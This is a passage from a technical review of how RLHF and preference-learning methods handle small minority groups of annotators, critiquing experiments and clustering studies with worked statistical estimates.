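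The majority's results support the same conclusion. With 99% of the data, the majority should have an excellent reward model, yet its score under MaxMin-RLHF is only 0.445. A likely explanation is that the second stage trains the language model on whichever reward model gives the lowest average reward. If that is a poorly fitted minority model, the language model learns to fit that model's errors, which can harm both groups.

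Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that MaxMin-RLHF needs a minority share of about 20% for the minority to reach rough parity with the majority. This estimate is best read as a description of one plot. In the text around that plot, the majority likes positive reviews and the minority likes concise ones, which differs from the main experiment. In the table above, the minority scores higher than the majority at every share, and no experiment used a share above 20%.

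### Mathematics problems and dialogue

The second task used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Correctness made up 20% of each group's score. The other 80% was brevity for the majority and elaborate, step-by-step explanation for the minority. The win rate is how often the model's answer got a higher minority score than the answer from a model trained with true scores.

| Minority share | Minority's score, MaxMin | Minority's score, SharedRep | Win rate, MaxMin | Win rate, SharedRep |
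|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 | 19.9% | 29.7% |
| 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 | 4.9% | 25.3% |
| 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 | 11.4% | 28.9% |
| 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 | 31.7% | 22.8% |

Training with true scores gave the minority 0.415. SharedRep-RLHF does better than MaxMin at minority shares of 1%, 5% and 10%, but does worse at 15% and 20%, by 6 and 9 points of win rate. Mukherjee and colleagues report a gain of up to 20% in win rate in the abstract of the version published at the AAAI conference in March 2026, which matches the 5% row. At that share, the MaxMin model seems to have followed the majority almost entirely, since the majority's score was 0.687, its highest with either method.

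These results are noisier than the paper's error margins suggest. MaxMin-RLHF does worse with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority, although it has five times as much minority data. The reported margins are between 0.002 and 0.004, far too small to explain a drop of 0.1, so they probably leave out the variation between training runs. SharedRep-RLHF's minority score is also oddly highest at 1% and lowest at 20%. Repeating the experiment several times at each share would show whether the crossover between 10% and 15% is real.

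The third task used single replies in a conversation. The majority valued harmlessness more than helpfulness, and the minority cared only about helpfulness. With a 1% minority, SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017, but each figure has a margin of 0.024, so the gain could easily be due to chance. The majority's score fell much more clearly, from −0.119 to −0.329. Mukherjee and colleagues describe this task as less favourable to their method because the minority was not the lowest-scoring group.

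The dataset had 10,000 prompts, so a 1% minority supplied only about 100 comparisons. The reward model, GPT-2 Large, has 1,280 output features, and a separate set of 1,280 weights can fit 100 comparisons perfectly in many ways. MaxMin-RLHF struggled at this share, as the known-membership benchmark would predict.

### Does a shared layer add information?

The paper's theory overstates how much sharing can help. For separate reward models, Mukherjee and colleagues use a bound on each group's error proportional to $\sqrt{d/N_u}$, where $N_u$ is the number of comparisons from that group. For SharedRep-RLHF, they give a bound proportional to $\sqrt{d/N}$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons from all groups. For a 1% minority, the second bound is ten times smaller.

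The second bound cannot hold in general for very small groups. Suppose the minority has made ten comparisons and the majority has made a million. The majority's comparisons can show which traits matter to the majority, but they contain no information about how much the minority cares about each one.

All of these experiments had two groups and at least two shared traits. One column of $B$ can then equal the majority's preferences and another the minority's, so the shared model can represent exactly the same pairs of groups as two separate models. Its best fit to the data is therefore also the same. A shared layer restricts the model only if it has fewer traits than groups. With two groups, that means a single trait, which would give both groups identical preferences.

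The gains on film reviews must then come from something other than the form of the model, most likely incomplete training. The researchers trained the reward models for only three to five passes through the data, while the majority's comparisons kept adjusting the layer that the minority's scores depended on. This would pull the minority's estimated preferences towards the majority's, which can help when the minority's data are very poor.

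### When pooling helps a minority

How useful that pull is depends on how much the groups disagree and how much the minority's own data can reveal. Suppose there are 1,000 answers to one kind of comparison, 20 of them from a 2% minority with known members. The majority chooses the first response 70% of the time. An analyst who wants the minority's score gap could use only the 20 minority answers, adopt the majority's estimate, or take a weighted average of the two. The typical errors, in log-odds, would be roughly as follows:

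| Minority's true rate | Minority's answers only | Majority's estimate | Best weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 60% | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 1.70 | 0.47 |

When the groups agree, using the majority's estimate reduces the error sevenfold. When they disagree mildly, neither group's estimate is good by itself, and averaging them with about equal weight is clearly better. When the minority wants the opposite of the majority, the majority's estimate is so misleading that the best average gives it only 8% of the weight, and pooling hardly helps.

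If $D$ is the true difference between the groups and $s$ is the error in the minority's own estimate, the best weight on the majority is approximately

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+D^2}.$$

As the minority supplies more data, $s$ shrinks and the best weight falls. A method that keeps pulling just as strongly would help small minorities and hurt larger ones. This fits the crossover on the mathematics problems, where the groups wanted opposite styles and agreed only on correctness. On film reviews, the minority shared the majority's taste for conciseness, and SharedRep-RLHF was still ahead at 20%. This explanation is tentative because the experiments evaluated the final language models, not the reward models' errors.

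Nobody knows $D$ in advance. An analyst could estimate it from several other groups, if there were any, or hold back some of the minority's answers and check which weight predicts them best. With 20 answers, that check would be unreliable.

Pooling can also distort a minority's influence in a single reward model. Aouad and colleagues showed that when the features follow a bell-shaped distribution, the standard fit is proportional to a weighted average of everyone's preferences, with less weight on people whose choices are more predictable. A small group with strong preferences therefore has less influence than its size and the strength of its preferences would imply.

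Liu, Kiyohara and Dean, in *Data Mixing for Group Preference Heterogeneity in Collaborative Filtering*, found that the groups most similar to a minority are not necessarily the most helpful ones to borrow data from. They studied systems that recommend items based on other people's ratings. In their theoretical setting, the best mixture of data makes different classes of items as equally common as possible. On benchmark datasets, choosing the mixture carefully did not reliably help models of ordinary size, but it could help very small ones.

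Sharing traits could in principle make a hidden group easier to detect. In the earlier BIC example, a 2% group with 50 preference parameters improved the log-likelihood by 112, short of the required 235. With only three traits, all already known, the group would add three parameters, two for its weights on the traits and one for its share. The required improvement would then be about 14, far below 112. But traits learned mainly from the majority may leave out whatever makes the minority different, in which case the model could not detect the group however much data the analyst collected.

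### Experiments that infer the groups

The experiments that hide the labels either use much larger groups or do not measure whether the algorithm recovered a particular group. The table includes the one experiment with known labels for comparison.

| Experiment | Smallest group | Source of the memberships | Result for the smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues, three tasks | 1% | Researchers | Scores as above |
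| Chakraborty and colleagues, simulated annotators | 50% | Algorithm | Every user in the right cluster |
| Chidambaram and colleagues, national opinions | 15% | Algorithm | 71.0% accuracy (68.1% pooled, 70.3% with true labels) |
| Chidambaram and colleagues, personalities | 30% | Algorithm | 58.4% accuracy (51–53% pooled, 76–77% with true labels) |
| Aouad and colleagues, 200 personas | 0.5% | Algorithm, with 2 to 5 components | Not measured |

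Chidambaram and colleagues use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. Their version, EM-DPO, keeps one copy of the language model per component and fits the copies with EM.

One experiment simulated people from four countries using real opinion polls. Britain supplied 15% of the users, Indonesia 20%, Mexico 30% and Pakistan 35%. Each of the 1,500 training users answered 32 questions according to their country's poll results, so the British group had about 225 people and 7,200 answers. Most preference datasets contain far less information per person.

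EM-DPO was 2.9 percentage points more accurate than a single pooled model for Britain and 1.7 points less accurate for Indonesia, the next smallest group. Neither difference is convincing. The paper lists 256 evaluation examples, and if each accuracy figure comes from that many, chance alone would move it by about 3 points. Even training on the true labels improved accuracy by at most 2.5 points over the pooled model, so the four countries may have differed too little on these questions for the test to be sensitive.

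The algorithm can also score well without finding the groups. For each country, the researchers chose whichever component gave the largest average margin between chosen and rejected responses. Two countries could therefore share a component, and a country could score well with a component that mostly described other users. The paper does not report the components' fitted shares or how many users were correctly assigned to each one, although EM computes the membership probabilities needed for both.

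EM-DPO produced larger margins than training on the true labels, for instance 0.853 against 0.733 for Britain. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that the method may have found further structure within the countries. The accuracies are about the same, so the larger margins could also mean that the model is more confident without being right more often.

The other experiment simulated people with three personalities, in shares of 30%, 30% and 40%, who each gave a single answer. The first two personalities had exactly opposite preferences, which cannot be identified from two-way choices. Choosing among three options raised accuracy for these two groups from 51.5% and 55.0% to 58.4% each. This gain is consistent with the identifiability theorem, but it closed only about a quarter of the gap between pooled training and training on true labels. For the largest group, the pooled model was the most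 accurate method that did not use labels.

The researchers fitted four components, although there were three personalities, because a validation set drawn from the known groups favoured four. The largest regret over the four components was 4.14 with a single pooled model and 3.44 after EM-DPO's second stage. EM-DPO's guarantee has the same weakness as MaxMin-RLHF's, because the calculation omits the regret of any group without its own component.

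EM-DPO would probably be worse at recovering much smaller groups. It started with equal component weights, took its initial memberships from k-means and ran for only five rounds. All three made the 2% group hard to recover in the running example.

### Many small groups and few components

Aouad and colleagues simulated the most varied population. Their 200 personas came from long interviews with real Americans, and GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one response to another. Each persona made up 0.5% of the population, but the EM algorithm had at most five components, so it could not fit a separate component to each persona.

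Two randomly chosen personas also differed by an average of only 10 percentage points in how often they preferred a response, compared with 40 points for the groups in the running example. If two equal groups differed by 10 points on every comparison, then after five comparisons per person the separation would be about 0.45, and even the best possible rule would assign only about 59% of people correctly. It is therefore unsurprising that adding a third or fifth component made the results worse.

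The paper's main proposal, the sign estimator, chooses scores that agree with as many individual choices as possible, regardless of how large the score gaps are. It does not look for groups. With 200,000 comparisons, the pooled model's preferences were 63 degrees away from the population's true average, and the sign estimator reduced this to 41 degrees. It also outperformed EM without requiring information about which answers came from the same person.

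This is a good result for estimating average preferences, but it does little for a small minority. In any comparison where 98% of people prefer one option, the sign estimator selects that option. Its theoretical guarantee also assumes that tastes are distributed symmetrically around the average, and a 98–2 split is very far from symmetric.

### A penalty that favours equal components

MiCRo, the method of Shen and colleagues, could work against small groups by design. Its training objective includes a penalty that pushes the component weights towards equality, to prevent one component from dominating:

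$$\text{loss} = -\frac1n\sum_i \log\sum_k f_k(x_i)\,\sigma(d_{ki}) \;+\; \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_i\sum_k f_k(x_i)\log f_k(x_i).$$

Here $f_k(x_i)$ is the weight of component $k$ for prompt $x_i$, $d_{ki}$ is how much higher that component scores the chosen response than the rejected one, and α is 0.5. The second term is smallest when all the weights are equal.

In the running example, moving from weights of 98% and 2% to equal weights reduces the penalty by 0.30 per comparison. This is roughly 50 times the improvement in average log-loss from knowing every annotator's group, which is only about 0.006. Because MiCRo does not link a person's answers, two equally weighted components can also fit the data exactly as well as the true groups do. Unless the minority writes different prompts, the best solution under this objective therefore always has equal weights.

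MiCRo's second stage adjusts the weights using extra context, such as a user's instructions. This could give a small component more weight for the right user, but only if the first stage has learned that component's preferences. The training data do not test this with groups of people. In two of the three datasets, Shen and colleagues mixed preferences based on different rating criteria, such as helpfulness, and removed pairs on which all the criteria agreed. The MoPLEx experiments used four such criteria as the groups, and MiCRo did barely better than guessing.

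### Testing detection

An experiment could combine the small shares of SharedRep-RLHF with the hidden labels of EM-DPO. In the SharedRep-RLHF experiments, there are no simulated people at all. The researchers divide the comparisons at random between the two groups and always choose the response with the higher score. Testing detection would require these changes:

1. Create individual annotators, each of whom makes several comparisons as a member of one group, with realistic errors and some individual variation.
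2. Hide the group labels from the fitting algorithm, and vary the minority's share and the number of answers per person separately.
3. Include populations with no minority, to measure how often the algorithm reports a group that isn't there.
4. Record whether the algorithm detects a second group, the share and preferences it estimates, and which annotators it assigns to the group.
5. Train the same reward models with the true labels, so that any further loss must come from hiding them.

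Mukherjee and colleagues say in a footnote that when memberships are unknown, one can always use the clustering algorithm from MaxMin-RLHF. The fifth step would show how much worse the results are with that algorithm than with known memberships. They could be much worse, since in the running example the algorithm filled the minority component mostly with majority members.

The polling experiment would need few changes to test several minority shares. With 1,500 users, a 2% group would have 30 members, and one run of DPO training took about 15 minutes on eight high-end GPUs, so repeated runs would be practical. The results would depend largely on the choice of questions. The correlation test would have an expected z-score of about 13 if the groups disagreed on all 32 questions at the running example's rates, but about 0.7 if they disagreed on only eight and the analyst didn't know which.

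## Evidence from real annotators

Unlike in a simulation, nobody knows the true groups among real annotators. If a mixture fitted to their answers has no small component, there may be no small group, or the fit may have absorbed one. If a small component does appear, it could describe a group, a few eccentric people, or noise. Researchers have to rely on indirect checks, each of which can mislead.

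### Partial checks

Predicting answers held out from the fit is probably the most informative check. In the running example, 92 annotators choose the second response at least eight times out of ten, and most of them belong to the minority. On a new contested comparison, they would choose it about 63% of the time. If individual rates instead varied smoothly, with the same average and the same correlation between answers, annotators with equally extreme records would choose it only about 38% of the time, because much of their extremeness would have been luck. One more answer from each of 50 such annotators would usually distinguish the two cases.

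This check can work even if the fit has absorbed the group. The researcher can pick out the people whom the pooled model predicts worst and see whether it also mispredicts their next answers, which requires measuring accuracy for these people separately. If it does mispredict them, and they tend to agree with one another, they may be a group.

Studies of real annotators often don't test whether small minority groups can be detected. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) clustered annotators in 40 datasets by how often they agreed, and found that modelling the clusters gave better predictions than modelling each annotator separately. However, they scored the predictions against the majority's label, so the scores don't measure how well a minority is represented. They also set the number of clusters to the smallest number of annotators per item, so it depended on how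 the data were collected rather than on how many groups existed.

Another check is to refit the model to random subsets of annotators and see whether the same people still end up in the same cluster. A real small group can fail this check. If seven of 348 annotators belong to a group, a random half of the annotators will include two or fewer of them more than a fifth of the time. Clusters can also pass when there are no real groups, because an algorithm that splits a smooth range of opinion into three will split it in roughly the same places each time.

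Researchers can also compare the clusters with recorded traits, such as age or politics, that they left out of the model. A close match would be hard to explain as noise, but a poor match is weak evidence that a cluster is not a real group, since people can share preferences without sharing any recorded trait.

### Clusters of sexism labels

Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, clustered people who had labelled tweets as sexist or not. These annotators judged single texts instead of comparing them, but the clustering problem is similar. There were 348 annotators for English tweets and 390 for Spanish, and each labelled about 57 tweets. The researchers applied k-means to how often each person answered yes, how often they agreed with the majority, and how evenly they divided their answers between yes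 and no.

The 348 English-language annotators fell into clusters of 75, 224 and 49, whose members labelled 22%, 44% and 64% of tweets as sexist on average. From the reported averages and spreads, we calculate that individual rates had a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. With 57 randomly assigned tweets each, chance alone would produce about 6.5 points, so the annotators differed in how readily they labelled tweets as sexist.

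But they need not have formed three groups. If individual rates followed a single bell-shaped curve with the same average and spread, k-means would place three clusters at about 22%, 42% and 61%, very close to the observed averages. The observed middle cluster is larger than this model predicts, possibly because the study also used the other two features.

The study chose the number of clusters using the silhouette score, which ranges from −1 to 1 and compares each person's distance from their own cluster with their distance from the nearest other cluster. For English, the score was highest with three clusters, at 0.43. The study tested only two or more clusters, so it could not have found that there was just one.

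For the Spanish annotators, the score favoured two clusters (0.465) over three (0.349). Mohammadi and colleagues used three anyway, because the two-cluster solution put people who answered yes 7% of the time in the same cluster as people who did so 89% of the time. Three clusters also matched the English design. The effect on the smallest cluster was minor:

| Number of clusters (Spanish) | Smallest cluster | Smallest gap between clusters' average yes rates |
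|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% (about 74 people) | 18.8 points |
| 3 | 17% (67 people) | 20.4 points |
| 4 | 14% (about 55 people) | 2.4 points |
| 5 | 3% (about 12 people) | 1.8 points |

A much smaller cluster, of a dozen people, appears only when there are five clusters. The researchers regard this as fragmentation, and they may be right, but we can't tell from the sizes and gaps alone whether those people shared an unusual view.

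The choice of features mattered more. When the researchers left out the yes rate and again fitted three clusters, the smallest shrank from 49 people to 24 in English and from 67 to 28 in Spanish. The new Spanish clusters barely resembled the old ones, with a similarity of 0.14 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no more alike than chance.

The researchers then trained a language model to imitate each cluster. The model for the smallest English cluster labelled 64.6% of test tweets as sexist, close to the cluster's average of 63.5%. This match is limited evidence that the model imitates the cluster, because the test tweets came from six sets of six annotators, and only three of those 36 people belonged to the smallest cluster. Further training on the tweets on which the clusters disagreed raised the model's rate to 95.3%, higher than that of any of the 348 annotators. A model trained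 to represent a small group can therefore exaggerate the group's views, even if the group is real.

### Dissatisfied users of emotional support

*Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Pang and Kawahara, 2025) divides people seeking emotional support into a majority and a minority. Its dataset has 1,300 conversations, in which the person seeking help regularly rated the supporter's messages from one to five stars. The paper treats each conversation as a separate user and places users in the majority if more than 60% of their ratings were four or five stars. The remaining 18.6% of conversations make up the minority.

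An EM procedure then refined this division by repeatedly training one language model on each side and reassigning batches of conversations to whichever model gave their text a higher probability. The procedure started from the 60% rule, so it did not find the minority independently.

The rule would produce a minority even if all users were alike. Conversations had about five ratings each, and 81.5% of all ratings were high. If every user gave five ratings and each rating had an 81.5% chance of being high, 23% of users would fall into the minority. About 55% of that minority's ratings would be high, but the actual figure was 37%. Some users were therefore less satisfied than chance can explain. They might have had different preferences, stricter standards, or less helpful supporters.

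To show that preferences differed, Fu and colleagues compared ratings of cognitive support, such as questions and suggestions, with ratings of emotional support, such as reassurance and reflecting the person's feelings.

| | High ratings, cognitive support | High ratings, emotional support | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 91% | 94% | 0.42 |
| Minority | 33% | 44% | 0.50 |

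They conclude that the minority's preference for emotional support is stronger, and in percentage points it is, by 11 to 3. However, the majority's ratings were already so high that they had little room to rise. In log-odds, the scale that the Bradley–Terry model uses, the two groups' preferences differ by only 0.08, about half the standard error of that difference. The two groups therefore seem to have similar tastes but different levels of satisfaction.

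Clustering also improved predictions. For the minority, the F1 score for identifying low satisfaction rose from 0.29 to 0.80. But 63% of the minority's ratings were low, so a model that always predicted low satisfaction would score about 0.77 on data with that mix. For the majority, the clustered model scored 0.95, while always predicting high satisfaction would score 0.96. Most of the improvement could therefore come from learning each group's usual rating. For each model, the researchers reported results from the best round of EM, which they chose using the same validation data.

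They repeated the procedure with between 10 and 50 batches per group. The groups always started with equal numbers of batches, and after five rounds the minority group had between 34% and 45% of the total. Prediction scores were similar across these runs, which is mildly reassuring. But every run started from the 60% rule, and the paper reports how many batches ended up in each group without showing whether they were the same batches from run to run. We think this is good evidence that some users were persistently dissatisfied, but weak evidence that they wanted a different kind of support.

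### Testing whether clusters recover hidden traits

A few studies cluster people by their answers without using their recorded traits, then check whether the clusters match those traits. Vitsakis, Parekh and Konstas (2024), in *Voices in a Crowd*, did this with two datasets about political bias in news. In the larger one, 784 people judged whether sentences were biased. About 44% leaned left, 29% were in the centre and 27% leaned right. The researchers trained models to predict each person's labels without information about their traits, then clustered the models' internal representations of the individual judgements.

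A cluster counted as representing a distinct perspective if its mix of traits differed from the whole dataset's by more than 10 percentage points. The best k-means combination listed produced 19 clusters, of which seven met this standard for politics and four for education. Some other combinations produced no clusters that met it.

This is modest evidence that the method recovers political groups. If each cluster represented 41 people chosen at random, its share of left-leaning people would differ from the overall share by more than 10 points about a fifth of the time. This calculation is a rough guide because the clusters contained judgements instead of people. The smallest political group was also more than a quarter of the sample, and the test did not measure what fraction of right-leaning annotators ended up in the same cluster.

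Demographic traits may also be too weakly related to people's answers for this kind of test to work well. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, analysed eight datasets of safety judgements. Age, gender and ethnicity explained only about 5% of the variation between annotators on average, and so did their cultural region. If a trait divides people into equal halves and explains 5% of the variation in how strict they are, the halves' averages are 0.46 standard deviations apart. Even someone who knew exactly how strict each person was could then guess their trait correctly only about 59% of the time.

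In the sexism data, too, no single demographic trait was significantly associated with the English clusters. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) added demographic information to models of individual annotators' toxicity judgements and found no significant improvement. We should therefore usually expect clusters not to match demographics, whether or not the clusters are real. A fairer test would be to hide a trait that strongly affects people's answers and see whether the clusters recover it.

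### What existing datasets could reveal

Few preference datasets identify their annotators and have enough answers from each to detect small minority groups. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) introduced PRISM, which has conversations from 1,396 people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, a larger dataset with annotators in five countries. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) introduced DICES, which contains safety judgements of chatbot conversations. Every annotator in DICES-350 judged all 350 conversations, while each annotator in DICES-990 judged only some of the 990.

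We can use the correlation test formula to estimate the smallest group that each dataset could reveal. The table below gives the minority share at which the expected z-score reaches 3. We assume that the groups choose a given response 70% and 30% of the time on contested items, that everyone splits evenly on the rest, and that the analyst knows which way the minority leans but not which items are contested.

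| Dataset | Annotators | Judgements each | Smallest recorded ethnic group | Detectable share, all items contested | A quarter contested | A tenth contested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,396 | 19 | 8 people | 0.8% | 19% | none |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 67 | – | 0.1% | 2.6% | 21% |
| DICES-350 | 104 | 350 | 13 people | under one person | 3.0% | 25% |
| DICES-990 | 173 | 417 | 11 people | under one person | 1.9% | 14% |

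The assumed separation Δ depends on the number of judgements. In the three cases, Δ is 3.8, 0.9 and 0.35 for PRISM, and 16, 3.8 and 1.5 for DICES-350. PRISM's group of eight comes from all 1,500 people surveyed. The figures for DICES-990 include 13 annotators whom the researchers later removed for poor work.

The size of the smallest group that can be detected depends heavily on the share of contested items. If every comparison is contested, PRISM could reveal a group of about 11 people, which is still larger than its smallest ethnic group. If only a tenth are contested, it could not reveal even a split into two equal halves. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that roughly 10% of the items in their safety datasets are culturally sensitive, meaning that annotators from one cultural background would be likely to judge them unsafe although the pooled label was safe. Their definition differs slightly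 from our definition of contested items, but the estimate suggests that the right-hand column may be the most realistic for safety data.

Researchers can increase this share by changing the responses they offer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* tested this with PRISM's prompts and an AI judge that always chose the response closer to a given set of values, such as traditional ones. Fine-tuning on the judge's choices barely moved a model towards those values when the responses came from 21 models sampled independently. When a single model wrote several deliberately different responses, the fine-tuned models beat the original about 70–90% of the time. Community Alignment uses this method, so its comparisons are probably contested more often than PRISM's.

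The design of a dataset also affects whether the formula applies. The formula fits PRISM less well because people wrote their own prompts, whereas Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts that at least ten people answered. Annotators in both datasets evaluated several responses at once, which gives more information than the formula assumes. The DICES-350 annotators answered identical questions, but a 3% minority of them would be only three people. With 350 answers from each of the three, an analyst could be confident that they were unusual but could not tell whether they represented anyone else.

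As in the sexism data, ordinary variation among annotators could be mistaken for a separate group. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that annotators' inconsistency in a dataset of harm judgements varied continuously, with no separate cluster of unreliable people. A mixture model could still split these annotators into "careful" and "careless" components.

Written reasons might help distinguish these cases. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) trained a classifier to recognise annotators from their explanations. It was right 57.3% of the time with one explanation and 96.4% with the average of 50. This shows that individuals have stable habits, but it was not a test of whether they form groups. Community Alignment includes explanations for 44% of its comparisons, so researchers could check whether people in a small component also give similar reasons.

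### Opinion-mapping platforms

Polis is an open-source platform for public consultations. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's statements. The software records which votes came from the same person, and detecting minority groups requires this link. It then finds the two directions in which votes vary most and maps participants along them. It uses k-means to sort participants into between two and five opinion groups, choosing the number by silhouette score.

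This design suits large divisions of opinion better than small ones. To add as much variance as a division between two equal halves, a 2% group has to be about 3.6 times as far from everyone else as the halves are from each other. If there are two larger disagreements, the map may leave out the small group's direction. Even if it doesn't, k-means may split a large group before it isolates the small one, as it did in the running example. A Polis map with no small group is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one, and a different method might still find one in the underlying votes.
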